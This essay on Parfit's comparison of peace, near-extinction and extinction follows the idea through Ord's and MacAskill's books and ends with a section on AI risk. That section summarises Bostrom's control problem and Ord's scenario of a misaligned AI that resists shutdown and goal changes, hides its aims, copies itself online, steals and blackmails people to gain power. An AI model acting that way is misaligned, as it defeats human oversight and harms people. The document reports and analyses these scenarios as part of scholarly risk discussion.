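Ord then considers the character of humanity as a whole. He compares our species to an impatient teenager who takes risks without thinking about the decades ahead. Humanity lacks prudence when it ignores dangers to its entire future, and patience when it favours the present generation over all later ones. Ord calls such qualities *civilisational virtues*. This argument is also new, but it depends on the others, because neglecting the future is imprudent only if the future holds something worth protecting.

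Finally, Ord argues that we may be alone in the universe, in which case our extinction might end all moral action and all understanding of the universe by any of its parts. This argument resembles the appeal to ideal goods, since Ord values knowledge and justice. But Parfit's second group valued the highest achievements, whereas Ord's argument gives weight to there being anyone who can know or judge anything. It therefore supports preventing extinction without any assumption about how good our future will be, although it gives less reason to fear a dystopia whose rulers still understand the universe.

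Ord is most confident in the reasons based on the present and the future, but he presents all five to show that people from many moral traditions can share his conclusion. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that the arguments from debt and virtue are narrow parts of two broad traditions, and that other parts might count against his conclusion. For example, many philosophers hold the principle that causing harm is worse than allowing it. If we deflect an asteroid, we are in a way causally responsible for all the later lives, including the miserable ones, whereas we are not responsible in the same way for what follows if we let it hit. Defenders of the principle might therefore argue that deflecting the asteroid is wrong or, if it is permissible, that the moral conflict makes it much less important.

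This objection is much weaker for most of the dangers that worry Ord, because people would cause them, and someone who chooses not to release a plague does not become responsible for all later misery.

### Population ethics without Theory X

Parfit wrote his passage without having found the theory of future lives he was looking for, and Ord doesn't claim to have found it either. He discusses population ethics in detail in an appendix, and in the main text briefly answers those who think the absence of future generations is no reason to prevent extinction.

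Ord replies that such views have trouble explaining why it would be wrong to spoil the future through pollution or climate change. Parfit makes a similar argument with his example of a community that uses up its resources. Ord adds that all but the least plausible of these views support protecting future generations from an unrecoverable collapse. Since almost anything that could cause extinction could also cause such a collapse, he concludes that the dispute makes little practical difference.

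The essay *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics* challenges that conclusion, arguing that people might still have lives worth living after a permanent collapse. Some philosophers hold that adding happy lives is neutral and adding miserable ones is bad, a view called the *procreation asymmetry*. On that view, a long future of poor but tolerable lives might be no loss. Other views count the collapse as a loss, but a far smaller one than the loss of an interstellar civilisation. Preventing existential risk would then still have value, but perhaps less than improving the lives of animals in the near future.

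Parfit's Non-Identity Problem strengthens this objection. The people born after a collapse would not have existed without it, so if their lives are worth living, the collapse was not worse for them. Ord could reply that this only shows how implausible a strict person-affecting view is. That is reasonable, but he then has to reject such views rather than show that people who hold them should agree with him.

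Ord says that when he was younger, he sometimes took comfort in the thought that extinction might not be bad, since nobody would be left to suffer. He now compares this thought with Epicurus's claim that death is not bad for us because we won't experience it. If Ord stepped into traffic and died, his life would be worse because it would contain less good, even with no further suffering. He thinks extinction would shorten humanity's life in the same way. The comparison shows that something can be a loss even if nobody feels it. But the person who steps into traffic already exists and loses years of life, whereas people who are never born have no lives to shorten, so the comparison works best for someone who already cares about humanity as a whole.

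### Safety first, ethics later

Ord acknowledges that he might be wrong about our duties to future people, but he argues that we don't need to be certain, because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. If we invest in protecting humanity and later learn that this wasn't so important, we have wasted resources that could have served other good causes. If the duty was real and we fail to protect humanity, nobody can correct the mistake.

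Ord uses a similar argument to answer pessimists who expect the future to contain more bad than good. He argues that our descendants could come to know much more than we do about whether humanity should continue, so it should survive at least until they find out. Ord wants humanity first to reduce existential risk to a low and sustainable level, which he calls existential security, and then to enter a *Long Reflection*, a period for working out what kind of future would be best. He says that reaching safety is the task of our time and that "The rest can wait," as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

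Parfit also ended his book with hope for progress in ethics, but he didn't offer that progress as a reason to stay alive while we remain uncertain. Ord treats the absence of Theory X as a reason to protect humanity until someone finds it, whereas Parfit thought its absence undermined our beliefs about our obligations to future generations.

The reviewer's best objection is that survival can also close off options. Humanity might become trapped in a terrible future before anyone decides it would be better to stop.

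A simple example shows how much depends on this. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the future would be good, with a value of 1, and a 60% chance that it would be bad, with a value of −1. Count extinction now as 0, leaving aside the harm to people alive today. If nobody could ever change course, the expected value of continuing would be −0.2, so a pessimist would prefer extinction. If our descendants could always recognise a bad future and end it peacefully at little cost, the expected value would be 0.4, and Ord would be right. Now let q be the chance that a bad future becomes locked in before they can end it. The expected value is

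0.4 − 0.6 × q.

This is positive as long as q is below two thirds, but if a bad future is ten times as bad as a good one is good, q must be below about 7%. Ord's argument therefore needs an estimate of how likely we are to keep the ability to stop, and of how bad a locked-in future could be. The reviewer thinks a full calculation might still favour survival, but perhaps only narrowly, and concludes that some of the philosophy must be done before the Long Reflection.

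In his notes, Ord argues that people who accept the procreation asymmetry have a further reason to avoid extinction, because our descendants might reduce the suffering of alien life. The reviewer objects that this would mean creating miserable human lives for the mere chance of helping aliens. Ord's reason is weak unless such aliens are fairly likely to exist and we could reach them.

### One in six

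Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, which he compares to Russian roulette. Parfit made no such claim in his passage. His ranking concerns how bad extinction would be if it happened, and it would hold even if the chance were one in a billion. MacAskill (2022), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, notes that Parfit asserted that we live at the most important time in history but did not argue for it. Ord gives an argument based on probabilities. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of surviving ten more centuries. He concludes that this dangerous period, which he calls the Precipice, must end within a few centuries, either in safety or in disaster.

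Ord's estimate combines different kinds of evidence. Humans have survived natural dangers for about 2,000 centuries, so the risk from nature must be low, and he puts it at about one in 10,000 per century. New technologies have no such record. He puts nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about one in 1,000 each, engineered pandemics at one in 30, and misaligned AI, the largest risk, at one in ten. Together these come to roughly 14%, and most of the rest of his total comes from technologies we understand poorly or have not foreseen. Ord writes that his numbers can't be precise and are open to revision. He gives them because a phrase like "a grave risk" could mean anything from 1% to 99%.

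Nuclear war, Parfit's own example, contributes little to this estimate. Ord thinks even a nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that Sagan had warned of, would be unlikely to kill everyone. The explosions and fires of a full-scale war might kill 250 million people, about 3% of the world's population, and places such as New Zealand would probably survive the winter with most of their technology. If nuclear war were the only danger, existential risk this century would be about one in 1,000. The one-in-six figure also covers collapse and dystopia, so it is not an estimate of the chance of Parfit's third outcome.

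The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that there is little hard evidence about unprecedented events, and that a more sceptical reader might put the total risk at one in 1,000 per century. That estimate would not affect Parfit's ranking, but it would undermine Ord's claim about our time, because at that level of risk humanity would have a 99% chance of surviving ten centuries.

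### How much should we sacrifice?

The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thinks Ord's reasoning sets no limit on what we must do to reduce the risk of extinction. If every century of civilisation has the same value, V, and the risk of extinction is always one in six per century, humanity can expect to last six centuries, for a total value of 6V. Halving the risk in every century doubles the total to 12V, and halving it again doubles it to 24V. Each halving adds more value than the last, so there seems to be no point at which we have done enough.

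This result depends on reducing the risk permanently. If we halve the risk for this century only, and it then returns to one in six, the expected value rises from 6V to 6.5V. Even eliminating the risk for this century adds only V. Most of what we can do now probably has temporary effects, so it would not justify unlimited sacrifice. But Ord hopes to reach lasting security, and the objection applies to any policy that could achieve it.

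Ord's proposals are modest. He suggests that the world start by spending more on protecting its future than on ice cream, and says he is not asking people to drop everything else they care about. His proposals are reasonable whatever the limit should be, but they don't establish where it is.

The reviewer suggests finding a limit in the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's work. Like McMahan in 1983, Scheffler argues that much of what we do, from medical research to building fairer institutions, would seem pointless if we expected humanity to end soon. We therefore have a personal reason to want humanity to continue, but only long enough to give our projects a point. Later generations can take responsibility for what follows.

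This explains why people might work to prevent extinction without counting trillions of possible lives, and it avoids the unlimited demands. But it gives up most of Parfit's comparison. If only the next few centuries matter to us, our reasons are the same whether civilisation could last a thousand years or a billion. The view also gives us little reason to prevent a disaster that we could cause now but that would kill everyone only in the distant future, even if later generations might be unable to stop it.

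## What does What We Owe the Future take from Parfit, and what does it change?

MacAskill's book, published two years after Ord's, argues for *longtermism*, the view that improving the distant future is among the main moral priorities today. In *Announcing What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill (2022) called the book a complement to *The Precipice*. Ord left most of his population ethics to an appendix, but MacAskill gives the subject a chapter and writes that, of the fields Parfit started, it is the one that has "most shaped my worldview". Much of what he takes from *Reasons and Persons* therefore comes from Part Four, on future generations, rather than from the comparison near the end.

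### The riddle and the broken glass

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, MacAskill presents Parfit's three outcomes as a riddle, set in a world of ten billion people, to introduce the importance of survival. Clover (2022), in *William MacAskill*, reports that he considers extinction far worse than a disaster that kills 99.9% of people. With today's population, such a disaster would leave 8 million survivors, compared with 80 million under Parfit's 99%, so this version relies more heavily on the assumption that survivors would recover.

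*What We Owe the Future* starts its main argument from another of Parfit's examples, which MacAskill modified from page 315 of *Reasons and Persons*, according to the book's *End Notes*. A hiker drops a glass bottle on a trail, and a child later cuts herself on the pieces. MacAskill thinks it makes no difference whether this happens in a week or in a century. He adds, as Parfit had, that distance in time is like distance in space.

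This is a good reason not to harm future people, but it isn't a reason to prevent extinction. The example assumes that the child will exist, and if humanity dies out, no child will step on the glass. Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, makes the point with an asteroid that will destroy the Earth in 200 years unless we deflect it. Longtermists would urge us to deflect it because they want there to be people in the far future. If they only wanted to help the people who will exist then, they could stop worrying, because there would be none. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, complains that MacAskill presents "future people count" as uncontroversial, when he needs the claim that hypothetical people count.

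MacAskill cautiously assumes that the Earth will stay habitable for 500 million years, half of Parfit's figure, although the scientific estimates he cites for complex life mostly range from 0.8 to 1.3 billion. Unlike Parfit, he also multiplies the length of the future by its probability. A 10% chance of surviving for 500 million years gives humanity a life expectancy of at least 50 million years, so its future is long in expectation even if it will probably die out early.

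### The case against neutrality

MacAskill defends the claim about hypothetical people in his eighth chapter. He includes the subject because "it greatly affects how we should evaluate the end of civilisation" (quoted in Schliesser 2023, *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*). He argues against Narveson's view that making happy people is morally neutral.

One of his arguments concerns a woman who could have a child now who would suffer from migraines, or wait and have a different child who would not. She could also have no child. Suppose that adding a happy life makes the world neither better nor worse, and that both children would be happy overall. Then:

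- having no child is exactly as good as having the child with migraines;
- having no child is exactly as good as having the child without migraines;
- so having the child with migraines is exactly as good as having the child without.

The conclusion is hard to believe because waiting seems better. But waiting is not better for either child, so the case has the same structure as Parfit's Non-Identity Problem.

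The argument works against anyone who takes "neutral" to mean "exactly as good". Roberts describes having a third child that way, but only in cases that satisfy certain restrictions. Someone could instead say that having a child is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as having none, as might be true of two very different careers. The third line then doesn't follow from the other two. But this looser neutrality can cancel out other values, which was Mogensen's objection to it.

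Another reply is that the woman has a conditional duty. She has no reason to have a child, but if she is going to have one, she should wait. This fits what many people think about parenthood. It also implies that extinction breaks no duty to future people, because if nobody has children, the condition is never met. MacAskill wants a ranking of outcomes, and a conditional duty doesn't supply one, so the two sides partly disagree about what a moral theory has to do.

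MacAskill also relies on the fact that our actions easily change who will exist. Plant uses this fact against him. If a policy means that Bob will live instead of Angela, it hasn't made anyone's life go better, so the premise that we can improve future people's lives seems false. MacAskill can reply that a world with happier people in it is better even if it is better for nobody, which is the conclusion most people draw from Parfit's case about resources. But that reply requires an impersonal standard, and Plant is right that the book's opening chapter doesn't mention that he needs one.

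### A low but positive critical level

If adding happy lives is good, the simplest theory is the total view, which Parfit resisted because it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. MacAskill thinks that conclusion is hard to avoid on any view, and his reasoning refines an argument in *Reasons and Persons*.

The argument starts with 10 billion people at a welfare level of 100. The first step raises them all to 101 and adds 90 billion people at level 1, whose lives are just worth living. The original people are all better off, so this seems to be an improvement. The second step replaces that world with one in which all 100 billion people are at 12. This world is equal and has a higher total and average, so it seems better again. Repeating both steps, this time by raising everyone to 13 and adding 900 billion people at level 1, leads to a world of a trillion people at level 3 that seems better still.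 If "better than" carries over from step to step, a trillion people at 3 are better than 10 billion at 100. Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to reject one of the steps or deny that "better than" carries over.

Plant says that MacAskill and 28 other philosophers signed a statement that the Repugnant Conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject a view that implies it. Plant worries that readers will mistake this for a consensus in favour of the total view, which many philosophers still reject outright.

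MacAskill does not quite adopt the total view himself. He is unsure which theory is right, and ends up with what he calls a "low but positive critical level". A *critical level* is the welfare a life must exceed before adding it makes the world better. The view subtracts that level from each person's welfare and then adds up the results. With a critical level of 2:

| Population | Value on the total view | Value with a critical level of 2 |
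|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people at 100 | 10 billion × 100 = 1,000 billion | 10 billion × (100 − 2) = 980 billion |
| 2 trillion people at 1 | 2 trillion × 1 = 2,000 billion | 2 trillion × (1 − 2) = −2,000 billion |

The population at level 1 is better on the total view, and the one at level 100 is better on the critical-level view. Someone who is unsure which theory is right can end up with a critical level. If they give the total view 60% of their confidence and a view with a critical level of 5 the other 40%, and weight the theories accordingly, a life at level u counts for 0.6 × u + 0.4 × (u − 5), or u − 2, which amounts to a critical level of 2.

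A low critical level doesn't remove the problem. In the example, a trillion people at level 3 are still worth more than 10 billion at level 100, by 1,000 billion to 980 billion. The view also has the awkward implication that adding one miserable person at level −10 is better than adding a hundred people at level 1, because the miserable person counts as −12 and the hundred people count as −100.

The critical level makes little difference to Parfit's comparison if future lives are good. If their wellbeing averages 50, a critical level of 2 reduces the value of the lost future by 4%. But if a war's survivors had descendants for a billion years, all with a wellbeing of 1, their whole history would be a loss on this view, and extinction might be better. Parfit rejected a similar judgment about the people who survive in caves as the Sun grows hotter.

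MacAskill's argument depends on future lives being fairly good, and in his ninth chapter he considers whether they will be. He is optimistic partly because people often pursue good things for their own sake, but very rarely pursue bad things because they are bad. This is a reason to expect the best possible futures to be more likely than the worst. It is weaker evidence about the many futures in between, since most large-scale suffering is a side effect of something else, as in factory farming. MacAskill concludes that the future is bright, a conclusion Plant describes as speculative.

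### What happened to the ideal goods?

Parfit wanted to show that people who don't judge outcomes by the sum of happiness should still accept his ranking. MacAskill instead tries to persuade them that adding happy lives is good. If he succeeds, his conclusion is stronger than Parfit's, because a longer or larger future is then proportionally better. In a passage that Bramble quotes, MacAskill writes that doubling either the length or the size of a civilisation makes it "twice as good", provided that its people are well-off enough. But his argument gives readers who aren't persuaded much less reason to accept Parfit's ranking than Parfit's own passage does.

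Schliesser objects that anyone who values the survival of civilisation for its leisure, arts or sciences doesn't need a population ethics based on wellbeing. He also cites the economist Itai Sher, who points out that MacAskill allows in places for values other than welfare. Schliesser seems right about extinction alone, as Parfit's second group shows. But MacAskill also wants to compare extinction with other ways the future could go badly, and valuing the arts and sciences doesn't provide a way to weigh a shorter history against a worse one.

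Schliesser also worries about the policies that population ethics could lead to. MacAskill thinks having children can be good both for society and for the children, provided their lives are good enough, but he opposes restricting contraception or abortion. Schliesser replies that this still leaves governments free to encourage some people to have children and not others, as past advocates of population management did. MacAskill doesn't propose this, and nothing in the total view favours one group's children over another's if their lives go equally well. The history is therefore more a reason for caution about policy than an objection to the theory.

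### Bad or only sad?

Bramble argues against the claim that adding each new happy being to the world has intrinsic value, which he calls the "Heart" of longtermism. He notes that Setiya (2022) had already objected to longtermism on similar grounds in *The New Moral Mathematics*. Setiya writes that, for the longtermist, human history so far is to the future as a trip to the chemist's is to a mission to Mars. If new happy lives have no value in themselves, the size of that future adds nothing to the case for bringing it about.

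Bramble thinks that longtermists use Parfit's comparison as evidence for the Heart. In Bramble's account, they argue that extinction seems far worse than the death of 99% of people, and that the extra deaths can't explain the difference, so the loss of future happy lives must explain it. This reverses Parfit's argument, which started from what his two groups valued and concluded that extinction was a much greater loss.

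Bramble answers with a case called Utopian Extinction. After many millennia, everyone lives as well as possible, and nothing remains to discover or accomplish in art, science, philosophy or morality. People decide unanimously to have no children, and humanity ends. Bramble sees nothing to regret in this, although it prevents trillions of happy lives. He infers that the absence of those lives can't be what makes extinction bad in Parfit's war either. In another case, you have a wand that can create trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe nobody will ever reach or contact. It doesn't seem bad to put the wand down and get on with your life.

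Bramble argues that Parfit's third outcome seems so much worse than his second because it is extraordinarily sad, and people mistake this sadness for something bad beyond the harm to the last generation. He compares it to throwing out the treasured possessions of an old woman who died with no living friends or relatives, which he says is deeply sad but makes nothing worse.

The utopian case is a strong objection to the total view, which has to call that ending a colossal loss. But it doesn't affect Parfit's second group, who value the ideal goods. They can agree that the utopians lose nothing, because by stipulation the utopians have already achieved everything, and still think that extinction now would be terrible because so much is left to do. Bramble therefore moves too quickly from "not the missing happiness" to "only sad". He also assumes that extra lives have the same value in every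 setting, but they might matter a great deal when history has been short and often miserable, and very little once it has been long and wonderful.

The wand case is harder to answer. A longtermist can plausibly say that we can't intuitively grasp trillions of strangers, but the same doubt applies to the intuitions that made extinction seem so bad. If Bramble is right about both cases, Parfit's comparison is mainly about the harm to people who are alive, and the difference between peace and 99% of people dying is greater than the difference between 99% and 100%.

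### Collapse and recovery

MacAskill divides the ways of influencing the longterm future into safeguarding civilisation and improving its values. Under safeguarding he discusses extinction, collapse and stagnation. By collapse he means losing the ability to make most industrial and later technology, a much less severe loss than the return to life before agriculture that Ord means by the term. Stagnation in MacAskill's sense, unlike Bostrom's, need not be permanent. He treats it largely as a source of other risks, because a society that stopped advancing for centuries might be stuck with technologies that could destroy it and lack those that could protect it.

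In the chapter on collapse in *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill thinks civilisation would probably recover even from a war that killed 99% of people, as in Parfit's example. He points out in the notes that 80 million people, about 1% of today's population, was roughly the world population in 2500 BC, when there were already cities and states. He reaches that date by assuming steady growth of 0.04% a year from 4 million people in 10,000 BC. On the same assumption, a disaster that killed 99.9% of people would leave 8 million survivors, about as many people as were alive in 8300 BC.

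MacAskill credits Matthew van der Merwe with the worry about this comparison that starting small is different from shrinking to a small size. For example, MacAskill was perfectly healthy when he last weighed twenty kilograms, at age six, but he would die if his weight fell to that now.

Other evidence in the chapter concerns what survivors would have to work with:

- Hiroshima had between 255,000 and 343,000 people before the atomic bomb, depending on the estimate, and 357,000 by 1955.
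- Countries without a mutual defence alliance with a nuclear power have at least 230,000 libraries.
- Australia produces about six times as many calories as its people consume, and New Zealand about four times.

Hiroshima's recovery is weaker evidence than it seems that civilisation would recover from a global nuclear war, because the rest of Japan and the world economy could help the city rebuild, and after a global war there would be nobody to help. The libraries and farms are better evidence, because they make it hard to imagine a nuclear war after which nobody anywhere could farm or read.

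MacAskill is less sure that survivors would industrialise again. He admits in his notes that nobody knows how long isolated civilisations would have taken to industrialise, or whether they all would have. People in the Americas had farmed for thousands of years and were not close to industrialising in 1500. He thinks survivors would face fewer obstacles, because knowledge of industrial processes would probably last. But they would have less easily accessible coal, which he counts as a reason to leave fossil fuels in the ground today.

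*Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* summarises Alexandrie and Eden's challenge to the assumption that any disaster short of extinction leaves long-run population levels unchanged. How fully survivors recover matters as much as whether they recover at all. Suppose they are certain to rebuild, but their civilisation only ever achieves a share r of the value ours would have had. Ignoring the immediate deaths, the war that kills 99% of people then loses 1 − r of the future's value, and extinction loses the remaining r. The step from 99% to extinction is therefore r ÷ (1 − r) times as great as the step from peace to 99%, the same formula as for an uncertain recovery. If the rebuilt civilisation achieves 90% of its potential value, Parfit's last step is 9 times as great as the first. If it achieves only 40%, perhaps because cruel values won out during the dark age, the last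 step is the smaller of the two.

### Trajectory change

A future that is permanently 10% worse than it could have been involves no extinction and, on most definitions, no existential catastrophe. Beckstead (2013) accounted for such cases in his dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, by listing *trajectory changes* as a separate way of shaping the far future, alongside reducing existential risk and the ripple effects of ordinary actions. A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is at each time, whether or not humanity's survival is at stake. MacAskill's chapters on values are about such changes.

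MacAskill's case for improving values gives longtermism a second foundation. It doesn't depend on his argument about happy lives in the way his case against extinction does, because someone who thinks extinction is no loss to future people can still care how well any future people live. But it does require comparing outcomes that contain different people, which strict person-affecting views also make difficult.

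MacAskill evaluates a long-term change by multiplying its significance (how much better or worse it makes the world while it lasts), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (the extent to which it would not have happened anyway). Suppose a reform makes every year 5% better and lasts for a million years. If it would never have happened otherwise, it adds 50,000 years' worth of value. If someone else would have made the same reform 1,000 years later, it adds only 50 years' worth.

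MacAskill's main historical example is the abolition of slavery, which he argues might not have happened without a small group of early campaigners. Plant doubts this, because women's rights, gay rights and animal rights all occurred to many people at around the same time. He guesses that a particular campaigner usually brings reform forward by decades. Even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early, which Plant calls a magnificent achievement, those 300 years are less than a millionth of a 500-million-year future. He concludes that longtermism "looks dangerously like altruism for megalomaniacs".

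No historical example could really satisfy him, since nobody in 2022 can check whether a reform of 1833 will last a million years. MacAskill therefore needs another reason to think values could stop changing permanently, and soon. One of his arguments is that the present rate of change can't last. If the economy grew at 2% a year for ten thousand years, it would become 10⁸⁶ times larger, but there are fewer than 10⁶⁷ atoms within ten thousand light years of Earth. This shows that we live in an unusual period, but not that values will stop changing when growth slows, because a society's values can still change when its economy is static. His more direct argument is that a particular event, such as the creation of a world government or of very capable AI, might fix values permanently.

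### Against the two-way division of futures

If trajectory changes can matter this much, Bostrom's maxipok rule, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, may be bad advice. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues this in detail.

Count an existential catastrophe as 0. Let P be the chance of avoiding one and K the expected value of the future if we do, with P₀ and K₀ for doing nothing and P₁ and K₁ for some action. The action then changes expected value by

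(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The part before the plus sign is the action's *existential impact*, and the part after is its *trajectory impact*. Maxipok takes only the existential impact into account.

The paper's example is a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and less moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. With K₀ set at 1, the existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. The government makes things worse by 0.04, but someone following maxipok would still choose it. The government would be worth having only if it cut the risk by more than five percentage points.

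The example depends mainly on the words "at all future times". If people could reform the government after a thousand years, the loss would be 5% of the value of those years, or 50 years' worth. Removing a 1% risk to a billion-year future is worth 10 million years' worth. So the example refutes maxipok only if some non-catastrophic changes are permanent, or very nearly so.

Defenders of maxipok can also deny that there are many futures of intermediate value. Bostrom himself said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* states this more precisely as *Dichotomy*, the claim that almost all the probability lies in two clusters of futures, one with little or no value and one with very high value, and that nothing we do can put us between them.

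Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would move towards the best track over time, so a society that achieves 1% of the possible value would probably end up at 90%. The paper's counterexample is an immortal dictator who might discover what is good and not care, or avoid finding out for fear of being persuaded.

A cleverer version of the argument starts from how people spend money. Suppose a person's satisfaction is ln(x) + 0.001 × y, where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral causes. An extra unit adds about 1/x if they spend it on themselves and 0.001 if they spend it on moral causes, so once x reaches 1,000, all further money goes to moral causes. Someone with 2,000 units gives half of it, and someone with a million gives 99.9%. In a rich enough future, even people with weak moral motives would devote nearly everything to doing good. But some selfish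 desires don't weaken as people spend more on them, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. And people who do spend on their moral beliefs may have the wrong ones, and fill the universe with temples to their god.

Dichotomy might also hold because value has an upper limit that is easy to get near. The paper describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy, free people, with little suffering, in a world that is no longer destroying its environment. Few people would give this up for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of anything better. A function like tanh can represent this preference because it rises steeply and then flattens out just below 1. If the utopia's total wellbeing corresponds to 3, its value is tanh(3), or 99.5% of the maximum, and a future a thousand times larger could add only half a percentage point.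 This would also explain why Bramble's utopians seem to lose so little by stopping. But a future with a sixth as much wellbeing would have a value of tanh(0.5), or 46% of the maximum, so some futures could have middling value even if the limit is low.

*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects these arguments, along with the argument that the best uses of resources are vastly better than nearly all others. It adds that different groups may divide the future's resources. If a third of the galaxy goes to people who use it superbly and the rest to people who waste it, the result is neither a catastrophe nor a success. This seems to be the paper's most convincing point, because it requires only that no single group controls all the resources.

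None of this affects Parfit's ranking of his three outcomes, but it does make it harder to treat peace as a single outcome. Parfit could do so because he was comparing peace with mass death. For MacAskill, the differences between peaceful futures may be as large as the difference between survival and extinction.

MacAskill continued to press the question in 2025, in an online debate about whether to prioritise preventing extinction or improving survivors' future. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) includes a sample question for participants: does any way of making the future better have as much moral support as preventing extinction? This may be the hardest question for his side, because Parfit's utilitarians and his lovers of the ideal goods could both oppose a war that kills everyone, but they might not agree on which of two surviving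 civilisations was better, let alone by how much.

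## How was the argument applied to misaligned AI?

Bostrom listed AI as an existential risk in a 2002 paper, eleven years before he quoted Parfit. He ranked ways that intelligent life from Earth might suddenly die out, in rough order of likelihood. Badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any person, came fourth, just ahead of engineered viruses. The first three were the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in. In his example, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

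Bostrom listed "flawed superintelligence" separately under shrieks, his name for posthuman futures that cover only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In this scenario the machine takes over and pursues the faulty goals its makers gave it, but Bostrom doesn't say that anyone dies. He adds that a small group could also cause a shriek by imposing its own values on the world with a machine that did exactly what the group asked.

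These entries raise a question that Bostrom only touches on. He defines the sudden kind of disaster as one in which intelligent life from Earth goes extinct. But a machine clever enough to dismantle the solar system is intelligent and comes from Earth, so if machines can count as life, intelligent life from Earth has survived. In a footnote, he considers a superintelligence that holds humanity back forever, and says that how to classify this outcome depends on whether the machine counts as a form of posthumanity. Such classifications mattered little in 2002, but they matter much more to anyone who thinks, with Parfit, that extinction is terrible mainly because it prevents what would have come afterwards.

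In his 2013 paper, Bostrom quoted Parfit's passage and separately gave the example of machine successors without consciousness, but he did not use Parfit's comparison to make an argument about AI in particular.

### One chance to get it right

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) made the case about AI at book length. He argues in the preface that our fate would depend on a machine that surpassed us in intelligence, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. He calls controlling what such a machine does the *control problem*, and thinks we would probably get only one attempt at it, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop us from replacing it or changing its preferences.

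*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a summary on the website of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, sets out the book's central argument. A superintelligence could take control of any resources on Earth, including people. A system's intelligence does not determine its goals. Systems with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same means, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. So existential catastrophe is a plausible default result. The summary explains "existential catastrophe" as the extinction of human civilisation, which is narrower than Bostrom's own definition.

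The failures Bostrom lists in the book differ in what they destroy. A machine might achieve its goal as literally stated but in a way nobody wanted, or convert everything within reach into equipment for pursuing it. He also lists "mind crime", in which the machine creates conscious minds inside its own computations and mistreats them. Neither Parfit's passage nor a count of missing lives accounts for this outcome, which would be worse than an empty universe. Bostrom also describes a milder case, in which a balance of power keeps any single AI from taking over. An AI with an arbitrary goal would then resemble a charity whose mission came from a random word generator, "not a species-level threat, but surely a wasted opportunity".

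In his acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Parfit, Ord and MacAskill among about sixty people whose discussions helped to clarify his thinking. But his preface appeals to our loss of control and doesn't mention Parfit's comparison. The comparison could have supported little of his argument, because it concerns how much we would lose if everyone died and gives no reason to believe that a machine would kill us.

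### Losing control without dying out

The main text of Ord's section on AI in *The Precipice* doesn't mention Parfit either. *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reprints this section without its notes. Ord starts from the fact that humans, unlike chimpanzees, control their own future. He attributes this to our intelligence, so he thinks that if we built something more intelligent, we would lose our position unless we had a very good plan for keeping it.

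Ord then explains why such a plan is hard to make. One leading approach trains an AI agent with rewards, but nobody knows how to write human values into a reward rule or infer them completely from what people do. An agent that maximised a flawed copy of our values would have reason to avoid being switched off, because being switched off would reduce the reward it collected. For the same reason, it would resist changes to its goals, gather resources and hide all this until people could no longer stop it. Ord says it would not need robots to gain power, since Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained theirs by using words to get other people to fight for them. In his illustration, an AI hides thousands of copies of itself on the internet, takes over millions of insecure computers, steals money, and pays or blackmails people to follow its instructions. Human criminals have already done all of these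 things. He admits that the last stage, in which the AI gains enough power to control the world, is more speculative.

Ord writes that this outcome "needn't involve the extinction of humanity" but could easily be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have permanently given up control of its future. He adds that, with luck, we might still end up with a good or decent future.

The remark about luck makes sense if humanity's potential consists of good futures, since a benevolent takeover might destroy very little of it. Most people would probably still object to such a takeover, but perhaps because they value self-government for its own sake, which is neither of the reasons Parfit gave for fearing extinction.

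Ord's one-in-ten estimate for misaligned AI over the next century includes takeovers in which people survive, so it is not the chance that AI will kill everyone. He partly relies on a 2016 survey of more than 300 machine learning researchers. On average, they gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061, a figure also reported in Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, an adapted extract from the book. Half of them gave at least a 5% chance that AI's long-term effect would be extremely bad, such as human extinction.

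Ord's one-in-ten estimate would imply a one-in-five risk once such AI arrived if its chance of arriving this century were one half, or a one-in-ten risk if its arrival were certain. Ord calls the case for AI risk the most speculative case for a major risk in his book, but argues that a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a solid case for a tiny one, such as an asteroid impact. He also thinks AI could help protect us from other dangers, so he recommends caution rather than abandoning AI.

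### AI as a way of fixing values

MacAskill is less concerned with whether AI would end civilization than with whose values would govern its future. In *What We Owe the Future*, he uses Parfit's three outcomes in his case for survival, and argues separately that AI might lock in values permanently.

He was more specific in the 2025 online debate that Tremlett organised, where he wrote that lock-in this century is "quite a bit more likely than extinction" and gave two routes to it. Advanced AI might enforce institutions indefinitely, and might also keep their rulers alive indefinitely. Alternatively, star systems might be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settled one could keep it.

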